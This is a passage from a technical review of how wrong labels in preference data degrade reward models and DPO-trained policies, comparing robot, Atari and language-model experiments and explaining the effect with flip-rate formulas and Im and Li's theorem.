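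The researchers also tried *label smoothing*, a standard remedy for wrong labels. It replaces a definite label of 1 or 0 with 0.95 or 0.05, so that the reward model doesn't become too confident. On Walker, with 500 queries and the Mistake annotator, the gain over five runs was marginal. Label smoothing differs from the correction used in the Atari work, although Lee and colleagues present them as the same technique. Ibarz and colleagues adjusted the model's prediction instead of the label, which caps the loss on a wrong label. Smoothing leaves the loss uncapped, so its weak result doesn't show that the Atari correction was useless.

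#### Curves for a walking robot

*STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) plotted normalised return on Walker against noise strength, increasing the annotator faults from B-Pref step by step. PEBBLE was brittle, especially under strong noise. However, the horizontal axis shows the strength of the faults, not the share of wrong labels, so we can't tell from the curve how much performance PEBBLE lost at a noise rate of, say, 20%.

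They also varied the number of labels together with the strength of the noise. For PEBBLE on this task, quantity seemed to matter more than quality, since performance dropped sharply when there were fewer labels. But the comparison depends on the size of the steps. Cutting the labels to a tenth is a large change, and it may do more damage than a small increase in noise even if quantity isn't more important in general. The result therefore may not justify collecting many cheap labels instead of a few careful ones.

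Kang and colleagues designed STRAPPER to get more out of a small set of labels by adding unlabelled clips. It works in three stages:

1. A first reward model, the teacher, learns from the labelled pairs.
2. The teacher labels a much larger number of unlabelled pairs.
3. A second reward model, the student, learns from both sets and becomes the next teacher.

Methods of this kind often require the student to give the same answer when its input changes slightly. Kang and colleagues argue that this can backfire with preferences, a problem they call the *similarity trap*, because a small change can reverse the right answer. A car that drives straight is usually better than one that weaves, but not if it hits a pedestrian at the end. To counter this, they add a loss term that penalises the student for predicting the label of a random, unrelated pair. That label carries no information about the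 pair being judged, so the term discourages the student from learning uninformative patterns and pushes it towards confident predictions.

On Walker, STRAPPER held up better under noise than PEBBLE and than three other methods that use unlabelled clips. But with correct labels, its added term lowered performance on the walking tasks, which the researchers attribute to reduced exploration.

### Language models

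Gao and colleagues were the first to measure in detail how language models' performance falls as more labels are wrong. They trained their small policy, a version of Google's T5 language model, with DPO on summaries and dialogue, and repeated each experiment five to ten times with different random seeds.

The win rate fell on both tasks as the noise increased, slowly at first and then quickly:

| Noise rate | Effect on the win rate |
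|---|---|
| Below 30% | Ten more points of noise cost less than 10 points |
| Above 40% | Ten more points of noise can cost 20 to 30 points |
| 45% | Still above 50%, so training improved the policy |
| 50% | Below 50%, so training made the policy worse |

At a noise rate of 45%, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by only 55 to 45, but training on these labels was still better than no training. At 50%, the labels contain no information about quality, and training on them made the policy worse than the reference policy it started from.

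If a policy trained on random labels wins 48% of the time, and the win rate falls by 20 to 30 points as noise rises from 40% to 50%, then a policy trained at 40% noise would win roughly 68% to 78% of the time. Most of the benefit of training can therefore remain when 40% of the labels are wrong and be lost over the next ten points of noise.

According to the study's abstract, a 10-point increase in noise can lead to a 30-point drop in win rate, but this holds only at the steep end of the curve. People often cite the study for the broader claim that 10% more noise lowers performance by 30%. That can't be a general rule, because going from no noise to 40% would then lower the win rate by 120 points, and the largest possible drop is 100. For a dataset whose noise rate rises from 10% to 20%, the rule overstates the drop at least threefold.

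The benefit of reducing label noise therefore depends heavily on how noisy the dataset is to begin with. Gao and colleagues collected estimates of noise in real preference data from earlier work. Crowd workers disagreed with the accepted answer on 19% to 37% of pairs, AI systems that judge responses on 15% to about 41%, and reward models on 21% to 37%. If the curve applies to such data, cutting the noise rate from 45% to 35% improves the policy much more than cutting it from 20% to 10%, though the policy trained at 10% noise is still better than the one trained at 35%.

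At the same noise rate, random flips, stochastic choice and Gaussian error lowered performance by about the same amount, with no significant differences between them. The researchers concluded that the rate of noise matters more than its type. They tested each type separately, and errors were always independent from one pair to the next.

#### Two remedies that failed

Gao and colleagues tried two kinds of regularisation to make performance fall more slowly as more labels are wrong. Regularisation techniques keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. They hoped that a regularised policy would learn the broad pattern in the labels without learning the individual mistakes.

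The first was a larger β, which keeps the policy closer to the reference. It didn't reduce the harm from noise, and on summaries with random or stochastic errors it sometimes made the results worse. The second was more *dropout*, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Raising dropout above their default of 10% significantly lowered the win rate.

A larger β and dropout can't distinguish wrong labels from right ones, so they limit how much the policy learns from both. This may be why they hurt performance more than they protected it. Together with the marginal gain from label smoothing in B-Pref, these results suggest that restraining learning in general is a weak defence against wrong labels. They don't rule out methods that identify the wrong labels or adapt the loss function to them.

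#### Later and shallower curves

Later results for DPO show a smaller drop. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reversed up to 40% of the labels in two datasets. The win rate of ordinary DPO fell from 84.5% to 79.6% on Anthropic HH and from 60.3% to 55.5% on UltraFeedback, or about 1.2 percentage points for every additional 10% of labels reversed. Their policy was larger and newer, a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2.

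Existing noise in the data makes the contrast with the 2024 study larger. If 30% of the Anthropic labels were already wrong, reversing 40% of all labels would raise the noise rate to 46% (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4). The curve would run from 30% to 46%, which includes part of the range where Gao and colleagues saw the win rate fall sharply. On their figures, the rise from 40% to 46% alone should have lowered the win rate by 12 to 18 points, but the policy of Nishimori and colleagues lost about five points over the whole range.

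Much of this may be because the two papers define win rate differently. Gao and colleagues compared the trained policy with the policy from which training started, so a score of 50% means that DPO achieved nothing. Nishimori and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compare the trained policy's answers with a reference response for each prompt. A modern policy could beat many of those responses before any preference training. If the starting policy already won, say, 75% of the time, a fall from 84.5% to 79.6% would wipe out about half of what DPO had added. Readers therefore need the starting policy's score, as well as the scores after training, to interpret a curve.

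Performance fell faster on a simpler task in the same study. A small network learned to pick the larger of two handwritten digits, using the same logistic loss as an ordinary reward model. With 10,000 training pairs and no added flips, its accuracy averaged 89.8% over five runs. It fell to 80.8% with 10% flips, 73.9% with 20%, 66.2% with 30% and 58.3% with 40%. Each additional ten points of flips lowered accuracy by seven to nine points, so the decline was nearly linear. These results are for the reward model alone, without any policy training. Some labels were wrong even without added flips because the researchers sampled them from the Bradley-Terry model.

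A more recent result falls between those of the two DPO studies. Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, found that reversing 20% of labels lowered ordinary DPO's score by 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions. They used policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters, about ten times the size of the T5 policy, and averaged three runs. Their result shows that larger policies can still lose performance when labels are wrong, but a single noise level can't show whether performance falls at a steady rate as more labels are reversed.

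### What differs between the set-ups

The main experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| Study | Task | Training method | Number of labels | Errors | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues | Nine Atari games | Reward model and reinforcement learning, after imitation | 6,800 | Random mistakes, including 5–10% | Three in the main experiments, no figure for the mislabelling test |
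| Lee and colleagues | Four robot tasks | PEBBLE and PrefPPO | For PEBBLE, 500–2,000 (walking) or 10,000–20,000 (robot arm) | Six annotators, including one with 10% flips | Ten |
| Kang and colleagues | Walker | PEBBLE, with and without unlabelled clips | Up to 1,000 | Increasing strength, no noise rate | Three in the main experiments, no figure for the noise test |
| Gao and colleagues | Summaries and dialogue | DPO, 770 million parameters | Four pairs per prompt | 5–50% | Five to ten |
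| Nishimori and colleagues | Two sets of chatbot responses | DPO, 3 billion parameters | 20,000 per dataset | 20–40% added flips | Ten sets of generated responses |

The amount of data varies most. The summarisation dataset has 93,000 training entries and the dialogue dataset about 160,000. If Gao and colleagues drew four pairs from each entry, they had roughly 370,000 labels for summarisation and 640,000 for dialogue. Some of the walking robots learned from 500 labels. At a noise rate of 10%, a robot's reward model has 450 correct labels, while a language model with 370,000 labels has 333,000.

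A network may also see the same label once or thousands of times. Nishimori and colleagues went through their text data once, but their digit network went through its data a hundred times. Ibarz and colleagues refitted their reward model 500 times, on 100,000 randomly drawn pairs each time. They held back some labels to check for overfitting, which left at most about 4,300 for fitting, so a label from the start of training was drawn more than 10,000 times on average. Repetition gives a network more opportunity to memorise a wrong label, which is one reason Ibarz and colleagues needed several safeguards against overfitting.

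In the game and robot experiments, labelling continues during training. If a wrong label steers the policy towards bad behaviour, the annotator then sees clips of that behaviour and can correct the error. The DPO experiments use a fixed set of responses, collected before training. No new labels arrive if the policy starts to write differently, so training depends on the correct labels already in the set, but an early mistake can't affect which responses the annotator sees later.

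The repeats also measure different things. Gao and colleagues repeated their experiments with new random seeds, and their error bars reflect how much the results varied. Nishimori and colleagues used their ten seeds to generate new answers from the trained policies. This shows how much the win rate varies with randomness in the generated answers, but not how much it would change if they retrained the policy on a different random set of flipped labels. On Anthropic HH, their win rate was only 0.3 points lower at 30% flips than at 20%, a difference that a second training run could easily reverse.

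## Why does training survive many random errors and then fail?

Random flips weaken every preference in a dataset but don't reverse any if the flip probability is below one half. A policy can therefore learn the right order from badly corrupted labels if it has enough of them to average out the errors. The number of labels it needs rises slowly with the noise at first, then very steeply. This would explain why the curves that Gao and colleagues measured decline slowly below 30% noise and sharply above 40%.

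### The effect on a single pair

Suppose an annotator who makes no slips would prefer A to B with probability p. SimTeacher, the simulated annotator of Lee and colleagues, draws a preference with this probability and then reverses it with probability ε. The final label favours A if the annotator preferred A and the label stayed, or if the annotator preferred B and the label flipped. The probability of a label for A is therefore

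q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

Flipping labels with probability ε thus multiplies a preference's distance from an even split by 1 − 2ε. When ε is below ½, this factor is positive, so if A was the favourite before, it still is. At ½, every pair is split evenly, and above ½ the order reverses.

Suppose annotators prefer A to B with probability p = 0.9, and each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.2. The noisy labels then favour A with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, and the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), fall from 2.20 to 1.05. In the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds equal the difference in reward, so the noise cuts A's apparent lead over B by more than half.

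Strong preferences lose a larger share of their log-odds than weak ones. At 20% flips:

| True probability p | Log-odds | Observed probability q | Log-odds | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 29% |

Even if the annotator would always choose A, only 80% of the labels favour A, so the observed log-odds can't exceed 1.39.

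Because of this uneven shrinkage, corrupted labels no longer fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly. In that model, the log-odds of preferring A to C must equal the log-odds for A over B plus those for B over C. If annotators without slips prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, the model puts A ahead of C 98.8% of the time. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowers the first two figures to 74%, from which a Bradley-Terry model would predict 89% for A over C, but the actual figure is 79%. A reward model trained on equal numbers of all three pairs can't match all three figures, so it settles at about 69% for the neighbouring pairs and 84% for A over C, which keeps the order right even though the strengths are wrong.

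### The effect on a policy with a fixed β

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, work out where DPO ends up with such labels. The loss on a pair is smallest when

β log[π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)] = log(q/(1 − q)).

The log-odds of the observed labels, divided by β, determine how far the policy moves from the reference. Gao and colleagues used β = 0.5. At that setting, clean labels with p = 0.9 make the policy's odds of writing A rather than B 81 times those of the reference policy. With 20% of the labels flipped, the odds are 8.1 times those of the reference. If the reference policy wrote only these two responses, and equally often, the trained policy would write B 1.2% of the time after training on clean labels and 11% after training on corrupted ones.

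For this pair, flipping 20% of the labels has the same effect as raising β from 0.5 to 1.05. This may be why a larger β didn't protect the policies of Gao and colleagues, since it further limits how far the policy moves when noise is already limiting it. Lowering β would restore some of the lost preference strength, but no single value restores it for every pair, because noise shrinks strong preferences more.

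*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found signs of this shrinkage in reward models trained on real datasets with added flips. As the flip rate rose, the models' probability for the preferred response moved towards 0.5. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels also cut the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.183 to 0.086. The model trained without added flips was probably overconfident, so the shrinkage brought its confidence closer to its accuracy.

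### The cost in labels

If shrinkage were the only effect, a policy would still rank every pair correctly at 45% flips. But the formula gives the probability of a label, and a training set contains only a finite sample of labels. Count a label for A as +1 and a label for B as −1. The average over many labels is then (1 − 2ε)(2p − 1), and chance moves the average of n labels by roughly 1/√n. To keep chance equally small relative to a signal that flips have shrunk by 1 − 2ε, the number of labels has to grow by

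1/(1 − 2ε)².

| Flip probability | Labels needed, relative to none flipped | Clean labels to which 10,000 flipped ones are equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 6,400 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 3,600 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 1,600 |
| 40% | 25 times | 400 |
| 45% | 100 times | 100 |

Raising the share of flipped labels from zero to 10% removes about a third of the dataset's value, while raising it from 40% to 45% removes three quarters of what is left. If a policy is trained on many more labels than the task requires, the early losses hardly matter, but as flips increase, the equivalent number of clean labels eventually falls below that requirement.

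*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for a version of DPO whose loss corrects for flipped labels. Its error bound grows as 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip probability, so reaching a given level of performance takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels. The proof assumes that ε is known, that the policy has a simple form, and that the reference policy's responses cover the range of relevant features.

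The factor is a rule of thumb that fits close pairs best. For a pair with p = 0.9, clean labels vary little, so the same reasoning gives a factor of 5.9 at 20% flips instead of 2.8. This inaccuracy matters less because such pairs need few labels anyway.

Averaging out random errors also requires multiple labels, but most datasets contain only one per pair. The policy therefore has to combine labels from different pairs that it represents in similar ways. This works better when the model's internal representation clearly separates cases that call for different answers.

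### Im and Li's theorem

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) makes this dependence precise for a simplified task. The policy reads a prompt and chooses between two one-word answers, each of which is right for half the prompts. The theorem covers DPO, which uses a logistic loss, and two related methods, IPO (squared loss) and SLiC (hinge loss).

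The theorem rests on two main assumptions:

- *Clustered embeddings.* An embedding is the list of numbers by which the model represents a prompt, here in its last layer. Im and Li treat each embedding as a point on a sphere in d dimensions. The two kinds of prompt form two clusters, each scattered around its own mean direction. A concentration parameter, written here as k, measures how tight the clusters are. The angle between their mean directions measures how far apart they are.
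- *Finitely many training steps.* Training stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. The limit matters because a large network that trains for long enough can fit every label, including the wrong ones.

The proof starts with the direction of the first training step. Each prompt contributes an update along its own embedding, and flipping its label reverses that update. The updates sum to a vector along the difference between the two clusters' means. Flipping a fraction ε of the labels shortens this vector by the factor 1 − 2ε on average but doesn't change its average direction, and the direction alone determines which answer the model favours for a new prompt. Chance can still change the direction, but less so as the number of labels N grows. The limit on training steps then keeps the boundary between the two answers close to where the first step put it.

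The result concerns the *risk*, the share of new prompts for which the policy's implicit reward favours the wrong answer. With a probability that approaches one as N grows, the risk is at most

C · exp(−d k² / (5(2 + k))),

where C is a constant, provided that the flip probability stays below

½ − (a constant) × ((2 + k)/k) × √(log N / N).

The flip probability determines whether the bound on the risk applies but doesn't appear in the bound itself, so the guaranteed risk is the same at every flip rate up to the threshold. This matches the flat part of a degradation curve. More labels or tighter clusters move the threshold closer to one half. The theorem also requires the clusters to be sufficiently far apart. For loose clusters, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(k²(1 − 2ε)²), apart from logarithmic factors. This is the label requirement from the previous section with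 an extra factor of 1/k² for concentration, so halving k quadruples the number of labels.

Tight clusters also lower the risk. With 512 dimensions, the exponential term is about 10⁻¹⁵ at k = 1 but 0.47 at k = 1/8, where the bound guarantees almost nothing.

Im and Li also prove that performance approaches chance along a nearly straight line as the flip probability nears 50%, for any number of labels and any clusters. Reversing every label in a dataset produces a model that gives exactly the opposite answers, so the average risks at flip probabilities ε and 1 − ε add up to one. The risk at ε = ½ is therefore exactly one half, and the curve has no curvature there.

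The theorem describes how the quantities scale, but it can't be used to work out how many labels to collect. The formal version requires the two mean directions to be almost opposite, more than 157 degrees apart. It also limits how far apart they can be for a given N, and both conditions can hold only with more than 26 billion labels. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the predicted pattern appears in datasets of ordinary size.

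### The tests

Im and Li first generated 512-dimensional embeddings that fit their assumptions. They trained a linear model for ten passes through the data with each of the three losses, at flip probabilities from 0 to 50% in steps of 2.5 percentage points. They varied the concentration from 1/8 to 2 and the number of labels from 200 to 2,000, and averaged each curve over 100 runs.

The curves had the predicted shape. With tight clusters, accuracy stayed high over a wide range of flip rates and then fell almost linearly towards 50%. With loose clusters or few labels, it started to fall at much lower flip rates. The pattern holds for datasets far smaller than the formal conditions require, though these data had the structure that the theorem assumes.

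The second set of tests used Meta's Llama models and data from Anthropic's persona evaluations. Each persona dataset contains statements that fit or contradict a trait, and the model must learn which ones to endorse. Im and Li chose these datasets partly because they expected few existing errors. They also checked that the embeddings resemble the theoretical clusters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the embeddings had nearly the same length, with a standard deviation below 1% of the average. The average cosine similarity between an embedding and the mean of its group was 0.96, where 1 means the same direction.

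The researchers picked one trait with poor separation, a desire to remove safety precautions, and one with good separation, a willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between parties that can't influence each other). In Llama-3.1-8B, the mean embeddings of the two kinds of statement were 5.1 apart for the safety trait and 18.3 apart for the trading trait. They trained all the model's parameters for two passes through 90% of the statements, tested the model on the rest, and averaged the results of ten runs.

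Accuracy on the trading trait held up until a higher noise rate. On the safety trait it turned into a linear decline sooner. The model mattered too:

| Model | Distance, safety trait | Distance, trading trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

The Instruct model, which had already been trained to follow instructions, tolerated flipped labels best on both traits, and the 3-billion-parameter model did worst. Separation therefore depends on both the dataset and the model. Beyond a certain distance, more separation added little robustness.

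Im and Li also tested errors that come from close calls, which they simulated using stochastic choice with a temperature τ. The trading trait, which was better separated, needed τ = 20.3 to produce 20% wrong labels, while the safety trait needed only 3.7. If errors come from close calls, good separation therefore helps in two ways, because fewer labels are wrong at a given temperature and each wrong label harms training less.

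These experiments support the theorem's account, but they cover only two traits, which may differ in more than separation. The comparison between models is even weaker evidence, because the distance between two means depends on the scale of a model's embeddings as well as on how distinct the groups are. Choosing between two short answers is also much simpler than writing a summary.

### Why published curves differ

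Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the gold reward, and they kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. With 10,000 training pairs and 40% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO still reached an average reward of 0.88, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. By the rule above, those pairs were equivalent to about 400 clean ones, which seems to have been nearly enough to learn such an easy distinction. The noisy runs were unstable, though, averaging 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600. Under the same noise, a policy trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model reached only 0.78.

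The same rate of label noise can be harmless in a large dataset and ruinous in a small one. If Gao and colleagues had about 370,000 labels for their summaries, flipping 40% of them left the equivalent of 14,800 clean labels. A robot's reward model with 500 labels has the equivalent of 320 clean labels after 10% are flipped, and 20 after 40% are flipped.

A model that represents the task well needs fewer labels, but how long it trains also matters. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that minimising the ordinary loss on noisy labels forces a reward model to memorise the errors. Memorising them would remove the benefit of averaging. Im and Li's limit on training steps excludes this situation.

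The digit experiment by Nishimori and colleagues, which made a hundred passes through the data, may be an example of memorisation. If the network had memorised every label and judged each new pair by the most similar old one, a flipped label would turn a right answer into a wrong one and vice versa. Accuracy would then follow the formula for q, with p replaced by 89.8%, the accuracy without added flips. For flip rates of 10% to 40%, the formula gives 81.8%, 73.9%, 65.9% and 58.0%, within about one point of the actual results. Poor separation would also produce an early linear decline, so the match doesn't prove memorisation.

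Errors by the judge flatten a win-rate curve, just as errors in the labels shrink a preference. If the judge picks the wrong response at random in 20% of comparisons, a true win rate of w becomes a measured win rate of 0.2 + 0.6w, so a true drop of 30 points is measured as 18. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by using their gold reward both to define the correct labels and to judge the results. When a language model judges instead, part of the apparent robustness may come from the judge's mistakes.

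**Noise already in the data.** Added flips correct some of the errors already in a dataset, so the two rates don't simply add up. If 25% of the labels are wrong and an experimenter reverses a random 40% of all labels, the noise rate becomes 45% (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4), not 65%. In general,

1 − 2 × total = (1 − 2 × existing)(1 − 2 × added),

or, in the example, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

When the experimenter reverses 0 to 40% of this dataset's labels, the actual noise runs from 25% to 45%. Each ten points on the curve's horizontal axis add only five points of noise, so the curve looks shallower than it should. But most of its flat part is missing, because the dataset has already lost three quarters of its value before the experimenter reverses any labels.

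A noise rate of 25% is realistic for HH-RLHF, the dialogue dataset in many of these experiments. Im and Li put its noise at 25% to 30%, citing *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024). *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels and then reversed the labels that contradicted the model's predictions, which were 25% of those for HH-RLHF and 20% of those for the TL;DR summaries. DPO produced better policies with the reversed labels than with the originals, which suggests that the procedure corrected more errors than it introduced. But the reward model was trained on the same labels, so the procedure may have missed errors that many annotators shared, and some of the labels it reversed may have been right.

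Researchers still often plot only the noise they add, even though existing noise may differ between datasets. Qu and colleagues flip labels in the existing TL;DR and HH datasets, and *PLC-DPO* (2026) swaps up to 30% of the labels supplied with UltraFeedback. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found that reward models lost confidence faster on HH-RLHF than on UltraFeedback as more labels were flipped, and suggests that HH-RLHF was already noisier. It also reports that HH-RLHF contains many more pairs of similar responses, which could explain the same result.

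### Where the explanation stops

Im and Li's theorem covers how a policy ranks two given answers, but a deployed policy has to write its own. When half the labels are flipped, the labels are random, and the theorem predicts that the policy ranks answers no better than chance. Gao and colleagues found that policies trained on such labels wrote worse responses than the reference policy. Measuring only how the policy ranks answers would miss this damage.

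The theorem also assumes offline training, with all labels collected in advance, which Im and Li list as a limitation. The 1/(1 − 2ε)² calculation doesn't cover the Atari and robot experiments either, where an early error can change which clips the annotator sees later.

Both the flip formula and the theorem assume a single gold reward. If annotators have different values, more labels only make the policy more likely to write what the majority wants.

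Finally, the errors must be independent of one another and of the content of the responses, because more labels don't average out errors that consistently favour one kind of response. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead models the chance of a flip as depending on the content of the pair.

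## Does it matter which labels are wrong?

Which labels are wrong can matter as well as how many. Gao and colleagues found that random flips, stochastic choice and Gaussian error did about the same harm at the same noise rate. But in later experiments with other kinds of error, concentrating errors on one kind of pair sometimes did more damage than spreading the same number at random, and sometimes less. These results are easier to reconcile if we look at the noise rate for each kind of pair instead of the average over the whole dataset.

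### The local noise rate

*Structured noise* consists of label errors whose probability depends on the content of the pair. Let ε(x) be the share of wrong labels among pairs of kind x, which we can call the *local noise rate*. The overall noise rate is the average of ε(x) over the dataset. The formula for random flips still holds, but separately for each kind of pair:

q(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ε(x))(p(x) − ½),

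where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of a label for A before and after the errors. The overall noise rate can therefore be well below one half even if the labels on some kinds of pair contain no information (ε(x) = ½) or favour the wrong response (ε(x) > ½).

All three noise types that Gao and colleagues tested keep the local rate below one half on every pair that differs in gold reward, as long as the overall rate is below 50%. With stochastic choice and Gaussian error, the local rate approaches one half when the gap in gold reward is small. The researchers had also dropped B-Pref's Myopic annotator, which gets certain pairs wrong every time. Their finding therefore applies only to errors that leave the right answer more likely than the wrong one on every pair.

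Suppose that a dataset has 10,000 labelled pairs, and the shorter answer is better in 2,000 of them. The annotators have a weakness for long answers, so all their errors fall on those 2,000 pairs:

| Errors | Overall noise rate | Correct labels where the shorter answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips on all pairs | 20% | 1,600 of 2,000 |
| Annotators reverse half of the 2,000 | 10% | 1,000 of 2,000 |
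| Annotators reverse all of the 2,000 | 20% | None |

In the second row, the overall noise rate is only 10%, but the labels are useless for learning when to be brief. If a policy recognises the prompts that call for brevity, the labels don't push it away from the reference policy on them. In the third row, every label favours the longer answer, so the policy learns the opposite of the right rule for a fifth of the prompts. It might do even worse when it writes its own answers, because the labels contain no information about when an answer is too long.

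More data helps when the flips are random, but not when annotators reverse half or all of the affected labels. With a million pairs instead of 10,000, random flips would leave 160,000 correct labels and 40,000 wrong ones, so the right answer would be even clearer. Reversing half of the affected labels would still split them evenly, 100,000 to 100,000, and reversing all of them would make the policy learn the wrong rule more reliably.

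The errors in the third row are also hard to detect. A reward model that always prefers the longer answer would agree with every new label from the same annotators, although it is right on only 80% of pairs. Searching for labels that contradict the reward model would therefore find none.

### Structured errors in robot control

The most systematic comparison of structured errors with random flips comes from *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers trained three simulated robots to walk or run (Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped) and a robot arm to use a hammer, sweep an object into a hole and press a button. They corrupted 10% to 40% of the labels and averaged five runs per condition. Their main types of error differ in which pairs they affect:

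- *Similarity noise* affects clips that resemble each other. In one version, the chance of an error is 1/d², up to a maximum of 1, where d is the distance between the clips. At d = 2 a quarter of the labels are wrong, and below d = 1 all of them are. Another version measures the distance after a neural network has compressed each clip.
- *Magnitude noise* affects clips that differ greatly in some physical quantity, such as the torque on the robot's joints. The idea is that violent movements look unstable and are hard to judge.
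- *Margin noise* affects pairs to which the current reward model gives nearly equal scores. At a noise rate of 20%, the annotator reverses every label in the closest fifth and none elsewhere.
- *Hybrid noise* combines the margin with similarity or magnitude and reverses the pairs with the highest combined score.

Margin noise resembles stochastic choice in concentrating errors on close pairs, but it is too harsh as a model of human hesitation. It makes all the labels on the closest pairs wrong, while a stochastic annotator gets at most half of them wrong. It also measures closeness by the reward model's scores, so early in training it can reverse pairs whose gold rewards are far apart.

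The researchers focused on RIME, a method designed for noisy labels, but also tested PEBBLE and two other methods without such protection. RIME treats labels that strongly contradict the reward model's prediction as suspect, and it reverses some of them. This should work poorly against margin noise, because when the reward model gives two clips equal scores, neither label strongly contradicts its prediction.

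Structured errors often lowered RIME's returns more than random flips did, but not always. At a 10% noise rate, returns on the walking and running tasks were lower under structured errors in 20 of 24 comparisons, but at 20% they were lower in only 11 of 24. Magnitude noise was sometimes much less harmful than random flips. With 30% of labels wrong, Walker's average return was 625 under magnitude noise and 363 under random flips, perhaps because RIME could detect the affected pairs by their large torques.

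#### Where the robust method did worse

The clearest failure of RIME came on HalfCheetah, under hybrid noise based on similarity and margin:

| Method | Errors | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | Random flips | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| PEBBLE | Random flips | 635 | 584 | 466 | 234 |
| RIME | Hybrid | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |
| PEBBLE | Hybrid | 672 | 634 | 514 | 280 |

PEBBLE and RIME performed about equally under random flips. Under hybrid noise, PEBBLE did no worse than it had under random flips, while RIME did worse than PEBBLE at every noise rate and learned nothing at 40%. A plausible reason is that RIME compounded the errors by trusting wrong labels and discarding or reversing correct ones.

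On Quadruped, hybrid noise nearly eliminated RIME's advantage over PEBBLE but didn't reverse it. With 10% random flips, RIME averaged 575 and PEBBLE 268. With 10% hybrid errors, the averages were 326 and 308. Standard deviations were between 90 and 270 and each condition had five runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The abstract makes the broader claim that methods without explicit protection against noise can outperform RIME in most settings, based on RIME failing to come first in 94% of conditions on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. But if RIME and its three competitors were all equally good, RIME would miss first place 75% of the time, so the figures for Walker and Quadruped are evidence in its favour. Across the structured types in the published tables, RIME has a higher average than PEBBLE in 10 of 28 conditions on HalfCheetah, 20 of 28 on Walker and 24 of 28 on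 Quadruped.

The comparison between noise types is also biased. For the hybrid of margin and magnitude, the researchers tried several weightings of the two and reported the "optimum", meaning the most harmful one, for each task and noise rate. This makes the hybrid look more harmful than it would with one fixed weighting.

#### Errors that matter little

In a further test, models from the Qwen 2.5 VL family, which process images as well as text, replaced the scripted annotator. On CartPole, where the policy has to balance a pole on a cart, the smallest model mislabelled 45.8% of pairs. Training still reached an average return of −201, compared with −2,237 when labels were flipped at random at the same rate. Most of the model's errors involved pairs of images in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle, so these errors did little harm.

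The advantage disappeared with the larger models. Training on labels from one of them, 7% of which were wrong, led to a return of −158, compared with −22 for random flips, though each figure for the larger models comes from a single run. On a harder task, moving a football into a goal, no policy succeeded with either kind of error.

The harm from structured errors therefore depends on the gap in gold reward between the two responses as well as the local noise rate. Flipping every label on near-ties may be harmless, while flipping 60% of labels on pairs with a clear difference trains the policy to make a serious mistake.

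### Supervision from a weaker model

Scripted errors follow a rule the experimenter invents. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, instead used small language models as annotators, whose errors come from limited ability. These models supervised larger ones on maths word problems (GSM8K), database queries (BIRD), and a mixture of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests that the model should refuse (SaferPaca).

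For each task, they trained a small model on the correct answers to half of the problems, then had it write *demonstrations*, or example answers, for the other half. A second small model, trained to pick the better of two answers, served as the simulated annotator. The larger model first learned to imitate the demonstrations, a step called *supervised fine-tuning*, and then went through several rounds of DPO on the annotator's choices. Both the demonstrations and the choices therefore contained errors.

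Supervised fine-tuning worked fairly well. On every task, the larger model outperformed the small one whose answers it had imitated, though it remained well below a model trained on correct answers. DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the model worse. On maths problems, with a 2-billion-parameter model supervising one of 7 billion, accuracy fell from round to round:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
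|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO with softened labels (cDPO) | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| DPO corrected for random flips (rDPO) | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The third row shows results for Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' method, which assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Here it did no better than ordinary DPO.

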